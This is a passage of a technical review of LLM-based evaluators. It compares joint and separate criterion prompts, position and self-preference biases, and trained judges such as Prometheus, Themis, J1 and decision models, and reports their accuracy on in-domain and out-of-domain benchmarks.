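| Adding reasons to separate calls | −1.5 | −2.0 |

The seven evaluators in the last column gave a usable verdict at least 90% of the time in all four setups. Showing evaluators the criteria together or separately made almost no difference without reasons, but with reasons, separate calls did worse for all twelve.

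Adding reasons to joint calls helps slightly, mostly by improving the format of answers. The three models that most often gave unusable answers gained 7.0 points on average, largely because more of their answers contained a readable verdict. Six of the other nine models got worse.

It is less clear why asking for reasons hurt results in separate calls. The losses were largest on truthfulness (4.6 points), safety (1.7) and relevance (1.3), the three criteria on which annotators most often saw a tie. There were no losses on naturalness or overall quality. The evaluators already chose ties far less often than the annotators did, and having to explain which response is more truthful may make a model even more likely to find a difference.

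Another possible explanation is that the joint prompt has the model write its reasons for all five criteria before giving any verdict, so each verdict follows a fuller discussion of the pair. Each reason was twice as long in separate calls, at about 65 tokens against 33, but five short reasons together are still longer than one long one. If so, the influence between criteria that separate calls are supposed to prevent was useful here.

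The evaluator's reasons also did not reliably expose its mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read a sample of the reasons, without seeing the responses, and infer which verdict each one supported. When the evaluator's verdict was wrong, readers inferred that verdict from 87% of the reasons and the correct one from only 2%. A coherent reason is therefore weak evidence that the verdict agrees with a human's.

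PRIMEAPE is not a very sensitive test of the halo effect. The annotator preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another in only 10.2% of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, a halo effect could turn a tie into a preference, but there was no opposing preference for it to reverse. Judging each criterion in a separate call might therefore help with the mixed pairs without visibly changing the average.

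The choice of prompt could also have biased the comparison, because Mikhailov and colleagues chose each language's wording by its results in joint calls. But they used joint calls without reasons, where the gap was only 0.2 points, so the choice probably doesn't explain the 3-point gap with reasons. A more serious weakness is that only one annotator labelled each pair. Another person reviewed the labels, but nobody can calculate how often two annotators would have agreed.

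### Wording and answer order

For many evaluators, the wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice between joint and separate calls. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions of the joint prompt, which differed in the role they gave the model, the description of the criteria and the answer format. Across seven languages and five criteria, the same evaluator came first under all three versions in only 4 of the 35 combinations. No evaluator did so on naturalness or overall quality in any language.

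First place could change easily, since the best evaluators were close together and most languages had 200 pairs or fewer. But the differences weren't confined to the top evaluators. For a single evaluator in a single language, the best and worst wordings were on average 5.5 to 9.6 points apart, depending on the criterion. Phi-4-mini's macro-F1 in English was 38.4 with one wording and 17.5 with another, where nearly half of its verdicts were unusable. The strongest models were much steadier, and the averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 changed by less than a point.

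Mikhailov and colleagues also swapped the two responses in the joint prompt. On average, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same, ranging from 31.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The evaluators chose whichever response came first in both orders 15.0% of the time, and whichever came second 4.2% of the time. The preference for the first response was strongest on relevance and weakest on naturalness.

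The order of the responses doesn't account for all the changed verdicts. Qwen3-32B had almost no overall lean towards either position, yet it kept only 68.1% of its verdicts after the swap. Many of the models ran with settings that allow some randomness, and Mikhailov and colleagues collected one answer per request, so an unknown share of the changes would have occurred without the swap. They tried the swap only in joint calls, so it is unknown whether separate calls would be steadier.

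### Evidence from scores

All the PRIMEAPE verdicts are choices between two responses, so some of the results may not apply to scoring one text at a time. Swapping the responses has no equivalent when there is only one. The harm from written reasons may arise because writing them makes models less likely to declare ties. If so, it may not carry over either, because a pointwise evaluator never has to declare one.

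The decision-model study provides indirect evidence on whether separate calls improve accuracy for scores and yes-or-no checks. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three prompted evaluators on 5,003 judgements, once with all the criteria in one call and once with a separate call for each criterion. They compared both sets of results with those of two decision models, Jev and the Decider, which always take all the criteria in one call. In both modes, each decision model was significantly less accurate than the prompted evaluators in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. If separate calls had made the prompted evaluators much more accurate, the decision models would probably have fallen behind more often in that mode.

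*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025), a study of search engines, seems at first to favour separate calls. It splits the relevance of a passage to a search query into four criteria: how precisely the passage answers the query, whether it is on the same topic, how much of it concerns the query, and whether it gives useful context. The model grades each criterion from 0 to 3 in a separate call, and a fifth call combines the grades into one relevance label on the same scale.

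For a query about whether larger lobsters become tougher when cooked, a passage about overcooking lobster tails got 1 for exactness and 2 for each of the other criteria, and its final label was 2. A passage comparing the texture of the knuckle, tail and claws got 2 for topic and 1 for each of the other criteria, and its final label was 1. Human assessors gave the same two labels.

The labels were meant to rank search systems. In a 2024 competition, the method had the highest Spearman's correlation with the human-based ranking, at 0.992, using only the small Llama 3 8B. The next entry reached 0.991, and all of the top fifteen were above 0.98. But only 39% of the labels for individual passages matched the human ones. In most of the large errors, the label was too lenient, which does little harm to a ranking if it affects every system alike.

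Farzi and Dietz argue that judging one criterion at a time makes the task easier, especially for small models, and lets a person check each grade. On the competition data, the advantage over prompts that ask for a single relevance label was indeed smaller with Llama 3.3 70B. However, the topic grade alone ranked the systems there as well as all four grades combined, so it isn't clear that the extra criteria contributed much. More importantly, they compared the method with single-label prompts, not with one call that asks for all four grades. The result provides some evidence for splitting a vague quality into criteria, but it doesn't show that the grades need separate calls, which made the method more than five times slower with the 8B model.

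Separate calls might be expected to reduce *self-preference*, an evaluator's tendency to overrate its own output, because a narrow question leaves less room for a general preference to affect the verdict. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", so the correct verdict was known. They divided the rate at which an evaluator wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, while rates of 30% and 20% would give a ratio of 1.5.

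When twelve models judged one instruction at a time, eleven had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were clearly distinguishable from 1. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, also judged one at a time, GPT-5 overscored itself by about 4 points out of 100 relative to how it scored other models. This figure is an estimate because the reference scores came from a panel of five evaluators.

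Pombal and colleagues then had the nine open-weight models judge the checkable instructions in three other ways: giving a verdict on every instruction in one call, giving only the overall fraction that a response had followed, or choosing between two responses. Self-preference was slightly stronger when the models judged instructions one at a time than when they judged them all in one call. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question makes it easier to excuse a failure, but the models gave only true-or-false answers, without explanations that could confirm this. Asking for the overall fraction produced about as much self-preference as judging instructions one at a time. Choosing between two responses produced far more, possibly because a model can recognise its own response more easily beside another.

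## The case for training a dedicated evaluator

A better prompt fixes only some of a prompted evaluator's faults. Many models still favour whichever response comes first, and most give lower scores than people do. Training adjusts the model's weights until its verdicts match those in a large set of examples. Advocates think evaluation is a narrow enough skill for a small model to learn, and they expect that model to be cheaper to run and easier to control than a general one.

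### From examples to an evaluator

Developers first collect instructions, such as requests to summarise an article or fix a program, and have several models respond to them. They need bad responses as well as good ones, because a model can't learn what a score of 2 means from texts that all deserve a 5. People or a stronger model (the *teacher*) then judge each response and usually explain the judgement. The developers put this material into a fixed template, train the evaluator on most of it and test it on the rest.

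A training example based on summary B of the palace story would have the article, the summary and the definition of consistency as its input. The target output might be "The summary says that the tourist lost his footing, but it was the guard. Score: 2". In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce such targets. For $N$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a target $y_i$ of $T_i$ tokens, the loss is

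$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log P_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,1}, \ldots, y_{i,t-1})$$

The loss is high when the model, with weights $\theta$, gives the target tokens a low probability, and training changes the weights to reduce the loss. If the model gives the correct score a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the example's loss. At a probability of 0.8, it adds only 0.22.

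This loss isn't ideal for evaluation. It weights every token equally, so after a 60-token explanation the score is one of 61 terms, and most of the training goes into imitating the teacher's explanations. It also ignores the size of an error. If the correct score is 2, the loss is the same whether the rest of the probability falls on 3 or on 5.

Collecting verdicts to train on is the expensive part of building a dedicated evaluator. Of the eight early tuned evaluators that Gao and colleagues compared, only Shepherd was trained on verdicts from human annotators, and it had 1,317 examples. PandaLM, which was trained on verdicts from GPT-3.5, had 300,000. Human verdicts may be better, but it is hard to collect enough of them.

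### Designs up to 2025

The evaluators of 2023 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest because their base models are far behind current ones, but several of their ideas are still used. The table compares them with *Themis* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) and *Praetor* (Leng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), two later projects that took more care over their data.

| Evaluator | Parameters | Training examples | Verdicts from | Output |
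|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM (2023) | 7 billion | 300,000 | GPT-3.5 | Better of two, with reasons and a reference answer |
| JudgeLM (2023) | 7 to 33 billion | 100,000 | GPT-4 | Scores or better of two, with reasons |
| Auto-J (2023) | 13 billion | 4,396 | GPT-4 | Score or better of two, with reasons |
| Prometheus (2023) | 7 and 13 billion | 100,000 | GPT-4 | Score, with reasons |
| Prometheus 2 (2024) | 7 and 47 billion | 300,000 | GPT-4 | Score or better of two, with reasons |
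| Themis (2024) | 8 billion | about 67,000 | People and GPT-4 | Analysis, then score |
| Praetor (2025) | 7 billion | about 947,000 | Two language models | Score or better of two, with a critique |

JudgeLM's training randomly swapped the order of the two responses to try to remove position bias. If summary A is better than summary B, the correct answer changes from "first" to "second" when A moves to second place. A model that always prefers the first response will then be wrong about half the time, so that preference no longer lowers the loss. The training also left out the reference answer in a random share of the examples, which taught JudgeLM to work with or without one.

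Unlike Prometheus, Auto-J does not take criteria as input. The Auto-J paper sorts requests into 58 scenarios, such as writing an email or explaining code, and defines 332 criteria for them. GPT-4 saw the criteria for the relevant scenario when it wrote the training judgments, but Auto-J was trained without them, so it had to learn which qualities matter for which kind of request. This is convenient for users without a rubric, but those who have one can't make Auto-J follow it.

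Prometheus takes the user's rubric as part of its input. GPT-4 generated the training data from about 1,000 rubrics, writing 20,000 instructions and five responses to each, one for every score from 1 to 5. The rubrics varied so much that the model couldn't do well by learning a single idea of quality. However, Prometheus also takes a reference answer, which someone has to write for every new request.

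Prometheus could only score single texts. For *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of a base model to score and another to choose between two responses. They then merged the copies. In the simplest version, every weight in the final model is an average of the two corresponding weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{score}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{choice}}$$

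With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight of 0.2 in one copy and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.3. Merging can work because both copies started from the same model, so their weights still roughly correspond. Kim and colleagues found that the merged model did better than one trained on both kinds of example at once.

### Checking the training data

Hu and colleagues built Themis from existing human ratings. They collected 58 datasets covering nine tasks, including summarisation, dialogue and story generation, with about half a million samples in total. Many datasets named a criterion without defining it, so Hu and colleagues wrote the missing definitions. To get explanations, which the human ratings lacked, they had GPT-4 analyse and rate every sample ten times.

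Hu and colleagues also used the repeated ratings to select training data. They measured *self-consistency*, the share of ratings that match the most frequent one. If GPT-4 rates a summary ten times and gives it a 4 in seven of them, the self-consistency is 0.7. They gave priority to samples with high self-consistency and to samples whose most frequent rating was close to the human one, and kept only the analyses that ended in the most frequent rating. GPT-4 then reviewed the analyses to check whether each one supported its rating and kept to the right criterion. After balancing tasks, criteria and scores, Hu and colleagues had about 67,000 training examples.

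The analyses with other ratings were useful too. After supervised training, Hu and colleagues used them as the worse half of preference pairs, in a modified form of *direct preference optimisation*, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two outputs. For an input $x$, a chosen analysis $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \alpha\,|R(y_c) - R(y_r)|\right)$$

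averaged over all pairs. The two fractions compare the probability of each analysis under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with its probability under the model before this stage, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls as the chosen analysis gains on the rejected one. $R$ is the rating that an analysis gives, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings.

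The modification is the last term, which subtracts more for larger errors. If the right rating is 4, a rejected rating of 3 subtracts $\alpha$ and a rejected rating of 1 subtracts $3\alpha$, so the model has to lower the probability of the worse rating further to reach the same loss.

Leng and colleagues generated nearly all of Praetor's data with language models. Earlier projects often used one set of criteria for each type of task, but two requests of the same type can need different criteria. A model therefore wrote criteria for every question, using a fixed order of importance that put following the instruction and being correct before style. Two models then scored each response, and the researchers discarded the response if the two scores differed. Another model checked that each critique supported its verdict. People reviewed 100 samples from each part of the data and gave average ratings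 between 2.68 and 2.81 out of 3.

Praetor's training also combines the approaches of Auto-J and Prometheus. Each example randomly takes one of four equally likely forms, with or without criteria and with or without a reference answer. When the input has no criteria, the model has to write suitable ones before its critique. Leng and colleagues mixed in 300,000 ordinary instructions and responses so that learning to evaluate wouldn't make the model worse at following instructions.

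Leng and colleagues also tested the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, before evaluator training, so their results show what that training adds at a fixed model size. On Praetor's own test set, with criteria provided, training raised the correlation with the reference scores from 0.77 to 0.88, about level with the closed GPT-4o mini at 0.87. The gain was large on this familiar material but much smaller on some outside benchmarks.

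### Learning to reason before judging

Supervised training teaches a model to imitate existing explanations. In 2025 several groups turned to *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own reasoning and training strengthens the reasoning that led to a correct verdict.

The best-known example is *J1*, by Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta. They built 22,000 pairs of responses in a way that told them which response was better without having a teacher model judge. For mathematics problems, the worse response had the wrong final answer. For ordinary requests, a model answered a slightly altered version of the request, and they used that answer as the worse response to the original.

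The evaluator makes several attempts at each pair. In the simplest case, an attempt has a reward $r_j$ of 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then compares each reward with the others for the same pair:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two attempts out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58, so training makes correct attempts more probable and incorrect ones less probable. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero, so the pair provides no training signal.

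J1 addresses position bias by having the model judge each pair in both orders and basing part of the reward on getting both right. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise version, which scored the two responses separately and was rewarded when the better one got the higher score. This let them train an evaluator to give scores without any assigned scores in the training data.

This method fixes the problem of the 61 terms, because only the verdict earns a reward. But nothing checks the reasoning, and a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. The pairs may also contain errors, since an answer to a slightly altered request could still be a good answer to the original.

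Related projects used different training methods. In *RM-R1* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues trained a model on reasoning from stronger models, then applied reinforcement learning. Their evaluator writes a rubric before judging a chat response, but for a mathematics problem it first works out its own solution. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues returned to supervised training on a larger scale, with 2.5 million examples. They had the model generate many judgements and trained it again on those that reached the correct verdict. All these evaluators write long passages before answering, which reduces the cost advantage of a small model.

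### Returning only probabilities

Decision models take the opposite approach and write no reasoning. The first widely known one was Jev, from the company TypeSafe. Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI also offered one by October 2026, when *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) compared several. Google followed in November with a service that evaluates 1,000 questions in one pass, according to *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026).

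A general model runs its network once for every token it produces, so a 60-token explanation takes 60 runs. Google's model is faster because it scores all the permitted answers in a single run, as described in Newzroom dot Africa's *Google launches an API that quickly scores yes/no, multiple-choice and rubric questions* (2026).

Perplexity's Decider is the best-documented example, because the company has published its weights and disclosed its training data. Version 1.1, released on 5 October 2026, is fine-tuned from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. Of its 626,033 training rows, 530,103 came from tasksource, a public collection of labelled language datasets. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, the rest included synthetic rows labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but the published description of the data doesn't give their number.

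A user sends the Decider a text with a list of questions, one for each criterion, so it accepts new rubrics much as Prometheus does. Each question is one of three types. For a yes/no question, the Decider returns the probability of yes, and the verdict is yes if that probability is above 0.5. For a question with several labels, it returns a probability for each, and the most probable label is the verdict. For a question with ordered levels, the verdict is the probability-weighted average of the levels, calculated as in G-Eval and then rounded to the nearest level.

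The verdict can depend on whether the question is treated as a choice between labels or as a score. Suppose the probabilities for a summary are 0.4 for level 2, 0.25 for level 3 and 0.35 for level 4. Choosing the most probable label gives 2, while averaging the levels weighted by their probabilities gives 0.8 + 0.75 + 1.4 = 2.95, which rounds to 3. Level 3 is the least probable of the three, though it seems a reasonable compromise.

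The default threshold of 0.5 can also hide how well a model distinguishes faulty texts from sound ones. Saha describes an imaginary model that gives every faulty text a failure probability of 0.40 and every sound one 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate the two groups perfectly, but the default would miss every faulty text. Real scores overlap, so lowering the threshold also produces more false alarms.

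Saha tested how well six decision models found errors, such as failed bookings, in 100 records of conversations with an apartment-leasing agent. A developer building an alert system might want at least 80% of alerts to point to real errors and at least 80% of errors to trigger an alert. Three of the models, including the Decider, could meet both requirements with a suitable threshold. Finding that threshold takes labelled examples from the user's own work, so even an evaluator that someone else has already trained needs some human labels.

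The bigger drawback is that a decision model doesn't explain its verdicts. If an insurer's letter fails, the model can indicate that the letter probably didn't meet the criterion about citing the policy clause, but it can't identify the sentence at fault. Explanations are poor evidence that a verdict is right, as the PRIMEAPE readers showed, so lacking one matters less than it might seem. It matters more to someone who has to correct the letter.

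### Price, privacy and control

The most common argument for tuned evaluators is that each verdict costs little. Gao and colleagues say the early ones were cheap to run because most of them were small. The argument is stronger for decision models such as the Decider, for which Perplexity charges $0.02 per million input tokens and nothing for output. At that rate, checking a million letters would cost $20 if each request came to 1,000 tokens, including the criteria. A company could afford to check every letter it sends instead of a sample.

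Advocates also want to own the evaluator, because a company that has stored the weights can run the same model next year, whatever happens to the provider. Leng and colleagues list uncontrolled version updates and high prices among the problems of closed models. Such an update could change what a score of 4 means, which is a problem for a team that has set 4 as its pass mark.

Privacy is another reason to train a dedicated evaluator. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside service, but it can run an evaluator on its own machines. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. Those of the Decider take up about 54 gigabytes, so running it in-house requires more expensive hardware, and Perplexity's price no longer applies. The privacy benefit is lost if the hospital uses a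 closed model to label its training examples, because that also sends records to an outside service.

These points about ownership and privacy favour open weights more than training. A hospital could download a general model and prompt it, and it would have the same control. Jev and Google's decision model are tuned but closed, so their users depend on the provider as much as GPT-4's users did. Training adds the chance to use a smaller model, or one that doesn't generate text, for the same work.

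A less familiar argument seems stronger to me than privacy because it doesn't depend on open weights. 

Experienced graders often share conventions that never appear in the rubric, such as how many spelling mistakes a good essay may contain. A model trained on enough of their verdicts could learn these conventions. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that missing conventions explain part of the gap between prompted evaluators and human raters, though they haven't tested the idea. The results on the chemistry answers fit this explanation, since the small RoBERTa model trained on marked answers agreed with the graders more often than Gemini 3 Flash did with five examples per criterion.

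Developers can also correct a tuned evaluator by adding examples of whatever it gets wrong. But Gao and colleagues point out that when a better open-weight model appears, developers have to repeat the fine-tuning from scratch.

### Inherited errors

The oldest objection to this kind of training is that a model trained on another model's verdicts will learn that model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues raised it about the many evaluators trained on GPT-4's verdicts. The supervised loss doesn't measure whether those verdicts are correct. If GPT-4 gives summary B a 4 for consistency because it reads well, the evaluator lowers its loss by giving a 4 to similar summaries.

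Systematic mistakes in the teacher's labels do more harm than random ones, which partly cancel out over thousands of examples. If the teacher regularly overrates fluent writing, the evaluator will learn to do the same. A test set labelled by the same teacher won't reveal the problem, because an evaluator that copies the bias will score better on it than one that doesn't.

Human labels may help a trained evaluator outperform its teacher model. Themis, whose teacher was GPT-4, had human labels for all 58 of its source datasets. On SummEval, which Hu and colleagues kept out of the training data, Themis reached a Spearman correlation of 0.553 with the human scores, against 0.511 for GPT-4. This is some evidence that Themis went beyond its teacher, since an evaluator that only copied GPT-4 would probably not have outperformed it. On a set of dialogues, however, GPT-4 did slightly better, at 0.746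 to 0.725.

The other reply is to filter for agreement, as both Themis and Praetor do. This removes many bad labels, but the two filters have different weaknesses. Themis's developers favoured samples on which GPT-4 and the human raters gave similar scores. That excludes many of GPT-4's errors, but the excluded samples could have taught the evaluator where GPT-4 goes wrong. Praetor's developers compared two language models, which can only catch mistakes they don't share.

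Shared mistakes appear to be common. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In their own experiment, they took the Decider's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven datasets and checked how three prompted evaluators had answered the same items. In 86.5% of cases, the prompted evaluator had given the same wrong answer, compared with the 47.9% expected if errors were independent.

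The Decider may have inherited some of these shared errors from the model that labelled its synthetic rows, which is a sibling of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the three evaluators. Inheritance is a weaker explanation for the overlap with the other two, which come from Google and DeepSeek. All the models may have learned similar habits from similar text, and some of the human labels may be wrong or depend on conventions missing from the rubric. The overlap disappeared on learner essays, where the Decider's most confident errors were no more likely than chance to match those of the prompted evaluators. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why.

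## Accuracy outside the data an evaluator was trained on

Labels from the same teacher are one reason to distrust a tuned evaluator's score on its developers' own test. Another is that the test is usually *in-domain*, meaning that it comes from the same process as the training data, with the same kinds of request, answering models and rubric style. An insurer that downloads an evaluator to check its letters needs to know how accurate it is on text and criteria that its developers never collected. Most published comparisons on such unfamiliar data favour prompted models, but many of them compare a small, old tuned model with a much larger prompted one.

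### Two benchmarks with different winners

The early scores were close. Li and colleagues list correlations with human scores for G-Eval, which prompts GPT-4, and for X-Eval, a tuned evaluator built on FLAN-T5-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters. On SummEval, G-Eval led by 0.514 to 0.480. On Topical-Chat, a set of 360 replies from conversations, X-Eval led by 0.605 to 0.590. (G-Eval's scores for the individual criteria average 0.523 and 0.585, which differs slightly from the printed averages but leaves the order unchanged.)

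X-Eval's lead over G-Eval on Topical-Chat comes entirely from groundedness, or whether a reply uses the facts supplied for the conversation. X-Eval scored 0.728 on this criterion and G-Eval scored 0.536. On the other three criteria, G-Eval averaged 0.601 and X-Eval averaged 0.564.

X-Eval's training data covered summaries, dialogue and text generated from tables, so both benchmarks tested it on familiar tasks. Coming close to GPT-4 on these tasks is impressive for a very small tuned model, but it doesn't show how well the model would do on a new task.

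### Evaluators on one another's tests

Huang and colleagues tested evaluators on new material more directly by running JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on one another's test sets, changing each evaluator's usual prompt as little as possible. In the first three tests in the table, the evaluator chooses the better of two answers, and the figures are percentages of verdicts that matched the labels. In the Prometheus test, the evaluator gives a score, and the figures are Pearson correlations.

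| Evaluator | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus 13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| Prometheus 13B, scoring each answer separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
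| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 79.2 | 76.0 | 57.0 | 0.734 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

Prometheus has both the best result and the worst ones. On its own test it scored 0.864 to GPT-4's 0.742, although the labels on that test came from GPT-4. The GPT-4 in the table is a later version than the one that produced the labels and was given a different prompt, so Prometheus had probably learned how one version of GPT-4 graded in one set-up. It did about as well (0.869) on a part of the test that Huang and colleagues call out-of-domain, but GPT-4 had written and graded that part too.

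On JudgeLM's test, Prometheus agreed with only 24.6% of the labels, less than the roughly one third expected from guessing at random between "first", "second" and "tie". The answer format probably explains a good part of this failure, because Prometheus had been trained only to score one answer at a time. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and then compared the two scores, agreement rose to 54.2%. This is still poor, perhaps because whole-number scores from 1 to 5 produce many ties.

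The other three evaluators did much better when the format stayed the same. JudgeLM was almost level with PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and Auto-J beat PandaLM there. Auto-J, which was trained both to score and to compare, also beat GPT-3.5 on all three pairwise tests and nearly matched it on the Prometheus test. Huang and colleagues conclude that tuning ties an evaluator to the format of its training data. Their figures support this for the three evaluators trained on one format, but much less for Auto-J.

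All four tuned evaluators were trained only on single-turn conversations, and they did worse on longer ones. On MT-Bench, where each conversation has two turns, they agreed with the human labels 48.7% to 55.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4 on every test except JudgeLM's, which GPT-4 had labelled. Its weights are open, so the prompted models' advantage doesn't depend on closed weights. But DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than any of the tuned evaluators.

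### Polished wrong answers

The LLMBar benchmark tests whether an evaluator notices that an answer fails to follow the instruction. In its four adversarial sets, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better, perhaps because it is longer or more fluent. For example, if a user asks for a one-sentence definition of inflation, one answer might be a plain sentence and the other an elegant essay on monetary policy.

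On these sets, the four tuned evaluators picked the correct answer between 16.5% and 46.8% of the time, and GPT-4 between 64.2% and 76.6%. Random guessing would be right half the time. Some of the errors may be ties, which these evaluators can declare even though every pair has a correct answer. But where accuracy is around 20%, a preference for the better-looking answer is a likelier explanation. Even on LLMBar's natural set, where wrong answers aren't designed to look better, the tuned evaluators were right 53% to 70% of the time, compared with 93.5% for GPT-4.

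In a longer version of the paper, Huang and colleagues also tested a classifier built on DeBERTa, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. The classifier beat the best of the four evaluators on all four adversarial sets, by nearly 4 points on Neighbor and by 2 to 16 points on the others. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce fluent text will also prefer fluent text when it judges. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 was also trained to produce fluent text and did far better than DeBERTa.

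If the better-written answer is also the correct one in most of the training pairs, an evaluator can do well on similar pairs by judging the quality of the writing. An in-domain test might never reveal this. An insurer using that evaluator could then see a high score for a courteous, well-organised letter that cites the wrong policy clause.

### Changing the criterion

A general-purpose evaluator should also give different verdicts when the user changes the criterion. Huang and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks: HaluEval for factual errors, ToxicChat for toxic messages and SALAD-Bench for choosing the safer of two responses. They gave Auto-J and Prometheus either their usual general prompt or one that described the quality being judged.

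The specific prompt barely changed accuracy, lowering it by 0.3 to 4.1 points in eight of nine comparisons. On factual errors in summaries, for example, Auto-J reached 53.1% with the specific prompt and 53.5% with the general one, while Prometheus reached 44.5% and 46.6%. GPT-4 reached 72.0%. Huang and colleagues take the prompt's small effect as a sign that both evaluators had lost the ability to follow general instructions.

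The ninth comparison, on SALAD-Bench, is an exception. The specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so the model must have made some use of the instruction. Auto-J's developers left criteria out of its input during training, which makes it less surprising that the specific prompt made little difference in its other comparisons. The result for Prometheus is more damaging, because its developers built it to follow whatever rubric the user supplies.

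The test also lacks a control, because Huang and colleagues don't report how GPT-4 does with a general prompt on the same benchmarks. Murugadoss and colleagues found that full rubrics often add little for prompted models too, though they help a great deal with a few qualities, such as harmlessness. A fair test of Prometheus would therefore need results for each quality from both prompted and trained evaluators.

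Other changes to the prompt gave mixed results. When asked to explain before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual format and gave no explanation, while GPT-3.5 gained 2.7 points on JudgeLM's test and 5.6 on PandaLM's. Adding a few worked examples cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. It also cut GPT-4's from 75.8% to 64.9%, so the drop isn't limited to tuned evaluators.

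### Evaluators as classifiers

Huang and colleagues attribute all these failures to tuning. They argue that it turns a language model into a *task-specific classifier*, which sorts inputs into a few labels using whatever patterns worked in its training data and no longer draws on the original model's wider abilities.

To test this, they trained three models on each of the four evaluators' datasets. The first was Vicuna 7B, a general chat model, trained in the usual way to write its verdict. The second was the same model with its text output replaced by a new layer that could only return a label or a score. The third was a DeBERTa classifier about 20 times smaller. If judging in these tests required the abilities of a large language model, the first should have clearly outperformed the other two.

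The three models scored similarly on the JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus tests. They reached 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test and 72.4%, 70.9% and 72.3% on PandaLM's. On the Prometheus test, their correlations were 0.826, 0.846 and 0.835, all well above GPT-4's. DeBERTa fell behind only on Auto-J's test, where it scored 31.7% against the first model's 47.6%, probably because many of the texts were too long for it.

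The three models also made similar judgments. On JudgeLM's test, the F1 score between any two of them was 83 to 85, compared with 64 to 65 between each of them and GPT-4. Their F1 scores against the labels they had learned from were only 68 to 72, so they agreed more with one another than with the labels. This would happen if they had picked up the same shortcuts, or if some of the labels were random errors, which no model can learn.

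This is good evidence that a small classifier can pass an in-domain test, and therefore that passing one proves little about general judgement. It is weaker evidence about how tuning changed Vicuna, because models of different ability can get the same score on an easy test, and Huang and colleagues didn't compare the three models on a wide range of unfamiliar material.

They also trained Vicuna to reason before giving its verdict. This lowered accuracy on every test, although it might have been expected to preserve more of the model's abilities. On SALAD-Bench, which was outside the training data, accuracy dropped from 85.6% without reasoning to 75.2% with the dataset's own explanations and 72.4% with explanations by o1, a stronger reasoning model. Imitating others' explanations seems to have been a poor way to learn to judge. J1's reinforcement learning, which came later and doesn't rely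 on imitation, may work better.

### Small models or tuning itself?

Huang and colleagues show that these evaluators were not fit to replace GPT-4 for general use. But they did not test the four base models before tuning. All four came from the first two generations of LLaMA, and an untuned Vicuna 7B might well have failed on LLMBar too.

Some later tuned evaluators did better on data excluded from their training. The 8-billion-parameter Themis beat GPT-4 on SummEval, though it had trained on other summary datasets. The 27-billion-parameter Decider was seldom significantly less accurate than current prompted models.

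*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, March 2026) compared five specialised models with Qwen2.5 7B, a general model given a simple prompt. The test had 534 items in eight categories, including harmful behaviour, personal information, brand damage and factual accuracy. All five specialised models had lower average F1 scores than the prompted model. This seems at first to extend the older result to newer models.

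Four of the five, however, were safety filters: Llama Guard 3, Granite 3 Guardian and two sizes of ShieldGemma. Their developers did not intend them to judge whether a reply harms a brand. Granite Guardian beat Qwen in four of the six categories within its intended use, so the result mostly shows that safety filters work best on the kinds of content they were built to detect.

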